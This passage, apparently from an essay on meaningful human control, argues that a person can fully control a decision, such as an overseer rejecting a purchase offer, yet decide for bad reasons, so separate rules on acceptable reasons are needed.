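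Finally, a person can fully control an act and still do it for terrible reasons, as the doctor with the syringe does. Suppose the overseer reads every document and then rejects the best offer because the salesman once laughed at her. By the German criteria, she controls the decision as fully as if she had compared the valves. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could object that the decision does not reflect the reasons relevant to the purchase. This may not matter for valves, but it does when a doctor decides on a treatment or an officer decides on an attack. Criminal lawyers deal with a person's reasons elsewhere, for instance in the rules on justification and sentencing. A company that used the German criteria would likewise need separate rules about acceptable reasons for rejecting an offer.
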